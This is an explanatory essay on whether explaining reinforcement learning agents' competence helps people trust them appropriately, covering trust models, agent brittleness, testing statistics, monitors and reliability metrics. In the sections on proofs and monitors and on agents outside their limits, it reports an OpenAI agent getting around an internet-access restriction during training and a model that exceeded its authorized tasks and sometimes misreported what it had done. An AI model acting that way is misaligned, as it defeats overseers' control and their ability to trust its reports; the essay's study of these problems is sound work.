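# Trust in reinforcement learning agents for safety-critical use, and whether explaining their competence improves it

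## Trust, competence and reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Such agents have matched or surpassed human experts in several difficult games, and engineers also use them in industry. Before a hospital or an army hands a dangerous task to an agent, however, somebody has to judge when it will do well and when it will fail, and decide how closely to watch it. Some researchers therefore argue that the agent should come with an explanation of its competence, meaning how well it performs the task and under which conditions it succeeds or fails. They hope that people will then trust the agent about as much as it deserves.

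### A robot in a cratered field

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used a small simulated task in which a robot has to cross a field, roughly thirty squares long and eight wide, to reach a goal. Obstacles block its way, debris knocks it into a neighbouring square at random, and falling into a crater ends the mission.

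The state is the situation the agent is in, which here means only the robot's position. An action is one of the moves open to it: up, down, left or right. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers choose to express what they want. Conlon and colleagues set it at −1 for every move, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for driving into a crater, so that a short safe route scores best. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In symbols it is $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected total reward:

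$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward the agent will get from a state if it goes on following its policy. An action value narrows this to one particular first move:

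$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right] \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s, A_0 = a\right]$$

In this example with invented numbers, $\gamma$ is 1 and the robot is just to the left of a patch of debris. To go around the debris, it first moves up, which gives a reward of −1 and takes it to a square with a value of 88, so $Q(s,\text{up}) = 87$. Driving right, onto the debris, also gives a reward of −1. If the debris then throws the robot into a crater, counted as −100, one time in four, and otherwise into a safe square with an average value of 90, then $Q(s,\text{right}) = -1 + 0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times (-100) = 41.5$. The better policy goes up, and under that policy the robot's starting square has a value of 87. The worse move still gets the robot through three times in four, so an operator who watches one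 lucky crossing learns little about the policy behind it.

Conlon and colleagues calculated their robot's policy by value iteration, a planning method that works from complete knowledge of how the field behaves, so the robot did not, strictly speaking, learn. A reinforcement learning agent starts without that knowledge and learns how harmful craters are by driving into them, preferably in simulation. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks approximate the policy and the value function from experience, and these approximations can be badly wrong on terrain unlike the training terrain. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) point out in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy still produces an action at every step, whatever the situation. An operator cannot find the reason for that action by inspecting the model.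 A robot may therefore drive on unfamiliar terrain exactly as it did on familiar terrain.

How much this matters depends on how the agent is used. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Its examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. Under this definition, the algorithm itself does not make an agent safety-critical. A policy that is harmless in the simulated field would meet the definition in a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier.

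### Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and acceptance

In everyday speech, "trust" refers to several things that can vary independently. Trustworthiness is whether the agent deserves to be relied on for a given task. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the agent's advice, leaving it in control or overriding it. Acceptance is the willingness to adopt or deploy a system. A mining company can accept a robot by buying it and putting it to work, while the operators don't rely on it and steer it by hand all day.

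In a study by Conlon and colleagues, people's reliance on robots followed the robots' confidence reports, but their stated trust hardly changed. The study recruited 155 people online to supervise robots in a cratered field and let them switch between manual and automatic driving whenever they liked. In some tasks, a line above the map showed how confident the robot was of reaching the goal, and in others no report appeared. Participants drove more themselves when the report was bad or very bad, and left more of the driving to the robot when the report was fair or better. On a questionnaire about the robot's reliability and capability, accurate reports produced scores only slightly higher than no report, and the difference was not statistically significant.

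The researchers gave some participants robots that made randomly drawn reports. People tended to follow those reports too, so their reliance changed without a corresponding change in the robot's trustworthiness. Acceptance was not a factor because the researchers assigned the robots.

Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was part of the problem, because participants may have thought it was about the robot's driving, not its reporting. This is plausible because stated trust was much higher for robots that drove well than for robots that made half their moves at random. A study can therefore miss a real change in behaviour if it measures only stated trust, and it cannot establish what people think of the agent from behaviour alone.

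People outside the field may not draw these distinctions either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge the output of a program that classifies skin lesions. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and they had difficulty telling the three apart. The program was an image classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent, but people would probably have the same difficulty when rating an agent, so a high score for "trust" may be little more than a guess at accuracy.

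### What trust in a machine can rest on

The most influential account of trust, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), concerns people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust carries no risk until the truster acts on it, which in this model happens only if the level of trust exceeds the level of perceived risk. An operator who trusts two robots equally might therefore let the cheap one drive itself but steer the expensive one by hand.

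Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so people may trust a gifted analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. That person's general propensity to trust also matters, mostly before they know anything about the other party. Because ability is so specific, Mayer and colleagues insist that asking whether you trust someone also requires asking what you trust them to do.

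They also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. Two employees who don't trust each other may cooperate only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody risks bringing him any.

The account may not apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues restrict it to parties whom people perceive as acting with a will of their own. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A learned policy falls somewhere between a colleague and the weather, because it selects actions that serve a goal but has no goodwill toward the operator.

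*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on automation, meaning technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but note that its designers had some and that people readily attribute motives to machines, especially machines that speak. They therefore describe the basis of trust in terms better suited to machines. Performance, which is close to ability in a person, is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. Process and purpose are harder to establish for a reinforcement learning agent, because people cannot readily see how a neural network works and because the designers' purpose reaches the agent only as numerical rewards, which may express it badly.

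Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one step before the willingness to act that Mayer and colleagues describe. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Both accounts distinguish trust from reliance and treat trust as only one of the causes of reliance.

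### Trust that matches competence

Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and they call this match calibration. More trust is therefore not always better. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's competence, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. They also describe two properties that calibration alone doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust varies with the machine's competence. If a robot nearly always crosses one field and usually fails on another, but the operator trusts it almost equally on both, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. An operator whose trust is highly specific lets the robot drive on open ground and takes over near debris.

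People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

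The terms for the resulting behaviour come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give an example of misuse and one of disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

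Misuse and disuse are behaviours, while calibrated trust is an attitude. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to a system's capabilities and performance, and as reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. This is a reasonable ideal but a less reliable test, since a person with well-calibrated trust may still leave a good system switched off because of time pressure or workload.

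### Explaining competence and explaining decisions

If trust is to match competence, people need information about competence. Conlon and colleagues had their robot give it in a single sentence before the drive:

> "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

"Confidence" here is a label for the result of 100 simulated drives, not a feeling. The sentence is a competence explanation, information that tells a person when, where and how well an agent can perform. A fuller one might add that the robot usually fails where debris lies next to craters. Compare a sentence that the same robot might display halfway across the field:

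> "The green robot moved up because the square to its right held debris."

A decision explanation is information about why the agent chose one particular action. It lets the operator check that action, but not judge whether the robot will reach the goal. A robot that avoids a patch of debris for an excellent reason may still end up in a crater two moves later. A competence explanation helps the operator decide whether to let the robot drive, but does not explain any individual turn. Sequeira and colleagues make a similar distinction when they aim to describe an agent's competence by something other than its specific decisions, such as the situations in which it is more or less capable.

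In Lee and See's terms, a competence explanation conveys performance and a decision explanation conveys process. In practice, people infer each from the other. An operator who reads a sensible reason for one turn may conclude that the robot drives well in general, although the explanation contains no evidence of that.

Explaining an agent's competence should raise trust only where the agent deserves it. Finding that people trust an agent more after an explanation does not show this, because a persuasive explanation could raise trust regardless of how competent the agent is. Studies also need to test conditions in which the agent performs badly, where the explanation should lower trust, or at least not raise it.

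Older research on automation gives some reason for doubt. Muir and Moray, cited by Lee and See, found that a written description of a machine's purpose was enough to give operators high initial faith in it. Lee and See also cite a study of alarms by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. People normally respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but rumours that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this slowdown.

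## Why good test results may not justify trust

The obvious way to find out how good an agent is would be to run it many times and count its successes. Sequeira and colleagues argue that such counts are too little to go on when someone has to decide whether to delegate a critical task. Their argument takes up only a paragraph, but it is the main reason they give for explaining competence at all. In numbered form:

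1. Before delegating a task, a person needs to know that the agent can make the right decisions under the various conditions it will face.
2. A trained policy always selects some action, and nobody can read its reasons from the model.
3. Tests before deployment yield statistics about performance, but these do not show under which conditions the agent fails.
4. People therefore need a more complete understanding of the agent's capabilities and limitations before they delegate.

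Sequeira and colleagues call this understanding "essential to their acceptance by human collaborators". That is doubtful as a prediction, since people adopt many machines they know little about. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what would justify delegating tasks to an agent.

How much a person needs to know also depends on the stakes. People don't need a full account of a robot vacuum cleaner's limits to use it, so the argument matters mainly where failure is serious and hard to reverse.

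A reinforcement learning policy is built to always select an action. Image classifiers likewise label every picture, including pictures unlike anything in their training data. Designers can give an agent the option of stopping and calling the operator, but the policy must also learn from training situations when to take that option.

### What an average hides

Sequeira and colleagues trained an agent to command a small force in the strategy game StarCraft II. It had to destroy a building at the far end of a map, and the obstacles, enemies and starting units varied at random. Over 1,000 runs, the agent destroyed the building in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. The researchers grouped the runs using measures computed from the agent's networks, and found that the agent behaved very differently from group to group. When it captured aircraft, which can fly over obstacles,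 it used them to destroy the building, but when it captured tanks, they mostly wandered.

The 36% average is of little use to an operator. Suppose, hypothetically, that a third of the maps offer aircraft, and that the agent wins 90% of the time on those and 9% on the rest, which averages to 36%. An operator who relies on the average will reject the agent for missions with aircraft, where it would usually succeed, and expect four times its true success rate on missions without them. If the proportion of maps with aircraft doubled, the average would rise to 63% without any change in the agent.

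Averages hide the conditions that affect an agent's performance, but the test data may still contain them. Sequeira and colleagues drew their findings from the same 1,000 runs that produced the 36%. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) did something similar for an agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid while an adversary chased it. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to predict from the starting position whether the agent would succeed. The tree was right in 87% of cases.

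The tree's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was only 66%. Together the two figures imply that the tree predicted the rarer outcome correctly at most 45% of the time. If failures were the rarer outcome, as seems likely for a trained agent, the tree missed more than half of them. So test data can reveal some conditions for failure if somebody looks for them, but it is weakest on the cases that matter most for safety because it contains few of them.

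### Skilful play on one board

Tests can also mislead because they contain only situations much like those in training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes an agent that played Amidar, an old Atari game. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns reward for covering each line segment for the first time, and must avoid enemies. The agent seemed to play with some cunning, waiting in hiding places for enemies to pass and dodging onto neighbouring levels.

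Druce and colleagues removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier, but the agent did significantly worse on average. Removing more enemies made the effect stronger. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned no robust strategy and was only using the enemies as a signal for its next move. Someone who had watched only the normal game would have had no reason to suspect this.

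In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a version of the video game Amidar whose board they could alter, and classified game states by whether and how the agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no way of playing could produce, such as an opening board with one segment already filled. A test in the training environment covers only on-policy states. Witty and colleagues call success on these states "repetition" and regard it as the weakest kind of generalisation.

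Besides total reward, they measured how far the agent's value function was wrong. With $\hat{v}(s)$ for the agent's estimate and $v_\pi(s)$ for the reward that its policy actually earns from state $s$, the value estimate error is

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s).$$

A positive error means that the estimate was too high.

Small changes to the board had large effects. In one case, filling a single segment in advance cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to completing the level. The agent did worst when a few segments were already filled in or when the player started somewhere else. It then mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. On the normal board its value estimates were nearly right, with small errors in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high.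 This is a problem for any attempt to use the value function to warn operators, since those are the states where a warning would have been useful.

Witty and colleagues checked whether the altered games were simply harder by training new agents on each kind of altered board. These agents reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward with filled segments and 90% with moved starts, so both versions were quite playable. With enemies missing, even an agent trained for that condition reached only 14%. The filled segments and moved starts are therefore better evidence of brittleness than the missing enemies.

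A likely explanation is that Amidar always begins in the same position and the enemies follow fixed routes, so a memorised sequence of moves can score as well as a strategy. Training with more variety helped. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game earned almost twice as much reward on all the altered boards. Longer training on the normal game raised the normal score but slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with changes, so a developer who looked only at the score would have chosen the more brittle agent.

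### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Witty and colleagues studied one game and one family of agents, and both are now old. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran a broader test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They wrote over 200 variations of Atari games, most of them simplifications. In *Freeway*, for example, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. They tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four variations each, and every kind did significantly worse on the variations than on the original games.

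In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can find the ball by following the opponent. Agents learned to do this, and their play deteriorated when Blüml and colleagues' variation froze the opponent after each of its returns. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the agent, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. This supports the claim that nobody can simply read an agent's reasons from its model, and suggests that the available tools may make matters worse by making a wrong reason look plausible.

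Blüml and colleagues also had 128 people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play both the original and a variation. They report that people adapted far better than the agents. Some agents were less brittle than others, though. Those that worked with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost only about 20% of their score. Agents trained by a method called IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, still beat expert humans on average in the altered games, so an agent can remain competent even when its performance drops.

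Training methods may also narrow the gap between an agent's performance in training and in new environments. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated control tasks in which agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did well in their training environments and much worse in new ones. Adjusting the reward function, guided only by overall scores from a separate set of environments, raised performance in the new environments to the training level. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulation, and the method needs separate environments that are informative about those the agent will face later.

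*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested a small language model that wrote good plans in the domains it had trained on. It produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains. The plans had correct syntax and rarely broke the rules for individual actions, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. This is evidence that such failures can happen, but a test of one small model on two unfamiliar domains can't establish how common they are.

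Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not determined this choice, but Brown and Young could give each object a score for each agent and use the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right about 90% of the time on pairs they had held back. Agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

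This suggests that an agent's training history, as well as direct testing, can help predict what it will do in a new situation. But an agent's behaviour can be coherent and easy to predict yet still wrong, as when it reliably heads for crosses although its user wants anything red. The mazes are also toy environments, and it is unclear how well the approach would work for an agent whose surroundings have millions of relevant features.

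### What 2,000 tests without a failure establish

Suppose that an agent has completed 2,000 test episodes without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of so clean a record is $(1-p)^{2000}$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{2000} \approx \frac{3}{2000} = 0.0015$$

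If an agent completes about 2,000 test episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about once in 667 episodes. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If each episode lasted an hour, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A simulator can run many flights at once, but the tests then put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator.

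The calculation also assumes that the agent will meet the same mixture of conditions in use as in testing. Suppose that one test field in a thousand has debris right beside a crater, and that the robot in the cratered field example fails on half of those fields and on no others. Its failure rate in testing is 0.05%, and it has a 37% chance of getting through all 2,000 episodes without a failure. If a customer then uses it on terrain where a fifth of the fields have debris right beside a crater, it will fail on one field in ten, nearly seventy times the limit that the tester correctly calculated for the test mixture.

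Testing each condition separately would solve this in principle, but it soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and running 2,000 episodes for each would take more than two million episodes. Even then, the tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to list, and few people would have listed a pre-filled line segment as a hazard. The limit also stops being valid if developers keep retraining the agent and rerunning the same 2,000 episodes until it passes them all.

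### Relying on what one does not understand

Patients take medicines without being able to explain how they work, and passengers board aircraft knowing nothing about the pilot. If that is reasonable, it may seem odd to ask for more before trusting a learned policy.

The comparison with medicines partly supports the case for competence explanations. A patient may know nothing about how a drug works, but the leaflet lists who should not take it and which other drugs it interferes with. Much like a competence explanation, the leaflet describes conditions for use without explaining the mechanism. The comparison does count against requiring operators to understand the network itself.

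Pilots are a better comparison, because passengers get no leaflet about them. Passengers rely on a licensing system, whose examiners assume that a pilot who lands well in the test will also land well when some irrelevant detail is different. That assumption is fairly safe for humans but much riskier for a learned policy, since the Amidar agent failed when a line segment was filled in. A test of the same length therefore justifies less confidence in an agent than in a person.

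Having certifiers understand an agent while operators simply follow their verdict works well if operators have nothing to decide, or if certifiers can describe the approved conditions in terms that operators can check on the spot. It works less well if operators can take over at any moment, as the people supervising robots in Conlon and colleagues' study could, because a certificate issued months ago will not settle whether to take over in today's conditions. Certifiers also face all the limits of testing described above, so they still need information about the agent's competence. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) repeats the original argument almost word for word but offers its tools mainly to agent designers, who can use them to decide where an agent needs more training. The argument is easier to defend for designers than for operators in general.

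### Proofs and monitors

Engineers may be able to protect people without explaining anything to them. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of the world allows. With a complete map of the cratered field, for example, engineers might prove that the robot's policy never steers it into a crater. A runtime monitor checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that breaks a rule. The operator doesn't need to know how the policy works in either case. Where designers can state precisely what must not happen, these methods probably protect people better than an explanation that a tired operator may misread.

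Both methods cover only what somebody has specified. A proof about mapped craters does not cover an unmapped one. Debris can also throw the robot into a crater after a harmless move, so a strict monitor would have to block every patch of debris that borders a crater. On some fields this would leave no permitted route, and the robot would stand still. Standing still satisfies the safety rule, but a wounded soldier on the other side would get no help. Whoever sends the robot still needs to know how often this will happen.

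A monitor that only raises an alarm also leaves time for the agent to keep acting before people respond. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later.

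Proofs may eventually help with generalisation. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) criticises the usual practice of running agents in many new environments and counting successes, because reliable conclusions require so many runs. It proposes "certificates of correct generalisation" for families of tasks with a common structure, where an agent trains on a few tasks and should then manage the others. This would suit variations that fit a known pattern, but would help less with surprises outside the family.

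### Measuring reliability instead

Rabanser and colleagues want better measurements rather than explanations. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve metrics for AI agents. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it withstands small changes, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule.

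Their measure of outcome consistency is a good example of what an ordinary success rate leaves out. The agent attempts each task several times. If a share $p$ of its attempts at a task succeed, that task scores

$$1 - 4p(1-p),$$

which is 1 when all the attempts end the same way and 0 when exactly half of them fail. The agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

An agent that always succeeds at 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40 has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every one of the 100 tasks has the same success rate but a consistency of 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to do themselves, but users of the second have to check everything.

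Another metric, discrimination, is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent reported higher confidence for the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

They tested the metrics on 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on general research tasks and in simulated customer service, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while success rates rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled faults in their tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. In recent models, stated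 confidence was closer to actual success rates. On the research tasks, however, it did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it became worse.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that greater capability ensures reliability only for an agent that never fails, and current agents are far from that. They acknowledge that their study used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They tested language models with access to tools, so the scores provide little evidence about a policy trained to control a robot, although engineers could apply most of the metrics to one.

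This is a stronger challenge to competence explanations than the comparison with medicines, because a measurement can be checked and a persuasive explanation may be wrong. But measurement and explanation are compatible. A consistency score for a whole set of tasks is another average, so an operator can't use it to determine whether today's task is one of the 60 or one of the 40. Discrimination measures the quality of a confidence report that somebody is supposed to read and act on. It seems, then, that a competence explanation should give measured results for the current conditions, and that nobody should rely on one whose accuracy has not been measured.

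The reliability an agent needs depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. They want organisations to set minimum scores before deploying an agent, but only in addition to human oversight and monitoring.

### Able, but outside its limits

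They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. OpenAI met a related problem in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model meant to handle complex tasks with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Yet it had also become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. In the terms Mayer and colleagues use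 for people, the model had gained ability but lost something closer to integrity. A user who knew exactly which tasks it could complete would still not have known whether it would ask before going further.

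## How trust becomes misplaced and how that is measured

People can misplace their trust in an agent even when they have an accurate account of what it can do. They also go by what they heard about it beforehand, how purposeful its behaviour looks and the last mistake they saw it make. Any of these can lead them to trust the agent more or less than its competence warrants, and some common measures of trust cannot detect this mismatch.

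### How an operator comes to trust too much or too little

An operator who takes over a new robot for crossing cratered fields has an opinion of it before the first drive. In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors of trust in the program were people's general propensity to trust AI and their familiarity with similar systems. They also cite research by Nourani and others in which early cues anchored people's idea of how a system works and how much they relied on it. If the robot's first few fields happen to be easy, the operator may blame its later trouble with debris on bad luck.

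After a robot has driven successfully for some weeks, its operator checks the map less often. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Ventura and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, such as approving a bad route because the robot proposed it, from errors of omission, such as missing a crater because no warning appeared. An operator who checks less also notices fewer mistakes, so the robot's record looks better than it is, which gives the operator a reason to check even less.

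The operator's idea of how the robot works may also be wrong. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people tend to ascribe intentions to autonomous agents as they do to humans. When the robot swings wide around a patch of debris, the operator naturally concludes that it recognises the danger and expects it to do so on every field. The Amidar agent similarly looked as if it were hiding from its enemies, yet it played worse once Druce and colleagues removed one of them. An operator can observe an agent's behaviour correctly and still overtrust it because she attributes to it a strategy it doesn't have.

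Explanations can make misplaced trust worse. Checking a robot's reason takes more effort than noticing that it has given one. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Buçinca and others suggesting that people sometimes take an explanation as a general sign of competence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people who read long written explanations tend to believe whatever sounds plausible, without checking whether it is accurate or coherent.

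Trust can also fall too far. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whom Ventura and colleagues cite, found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Suppose the robot succeeds in its first 49 drives and crashes on the fiftieth. If the operator initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, her estimate of the chance that the next drive succeeds should fall from 50/51 (98%) before the crash to 50/52 (96%) after it. A two-point drop hardly justifies steering by hand from then on, but she may do so because the crash is easier to remember than the successful drives.

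A stronger reaction makes sense if the failure has a recognisable cause. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which people can learn to spot. If all errors were random, people could not learn to spot them, and the best policy would be to rely every time on whoever does better on average, human or machine. But if the robot crashed because debris lay right beside a crater, the operator should trust it much less on fields with that layout and about as much as before on others, so she overreacts only if she stops trusting it everywhere.

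Undertrust can arise without a failure, because people also turn down advice when they believe they can decide well enough without it (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*).

### Questionnaires, agreement and money at stake

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements about a program that sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." It is hard to know what a high rating on that statement means for such a program. Ventura and colleagues' participants struggled to tell trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart, and their ratings of the three correlated at 0.87 to 0.93.

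Ratings also predict behaviour imperfectly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Gyevnar and Towers argue for objective measures in reinforcement learning. They say that researchers who develop explanations for agents routinely leave people out of their evaluations, or ask them only how understandable or preferable an explanation is. The answers may depend on how the questions are worded and on who takes part. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do. A researcher might ask participants to predict the agent's next action, pick its overall goal from a list, or identify what would have to change for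 it to act differently. When people and agents work as a team, the researcher can record the team's score or count how often they get in each other's way.

These tests have right answers, so other researchers can repeat them and compare results. Gyevnar and Towers also list weaknesses in the tests. Participants may guess the next action easily, and predicting one action means little in a task that takes thousands. A team can score well without using the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers still want questionnaires to supplement the tests.

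The natural way to test a competence explanation is to ask people when the agent will succeed and when it will fail, or to let them decide who drives. Asking them to predict its actions and goals is not enough, because someone could predict each of the robot's next moves without knowing whether it will reach the other side.

Studies of AI advice often record the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which people agree with the advice, or the switch fraction, the share in which they change their first answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found each fraction in eight of them. Neither fraction reflects whether the advice was right. The counterpart for a robot is the control proportion, the share of the drive that the operator leaves to it.

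Trust can also be measured through delegation with money at stake. Before each task, participants choose whether they or the agent will do it, and the researcher pays them according to the result. This gives them something to lose, as Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires, and overstating their trust out of politeness costs them money. But each choice shows at most whether a participant rates the agent's chance of success above her own. If she expects to succeed 70% of the time, she should delegate whether she puts the agent's chance at 71% or 99%. She may also delegate because she finds the task boring. Laboratory stakes are also small. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, paid 12 cents for each correct answer.

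### When acceptance rises and discrimination falls

In this invented example, an agent gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All answers accepted | 74% | 94% |
| Gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers | 30 points | 5 points |
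| Share of accepted answers that are right | 86% | 81% |

With explanations, the user's acceptance rate rises by 20 percentage points, and she would probably report higher trust on a questionnaire. But she has almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers she accepts, 81% are right, barely more than the 80% she would get by accepting everything.

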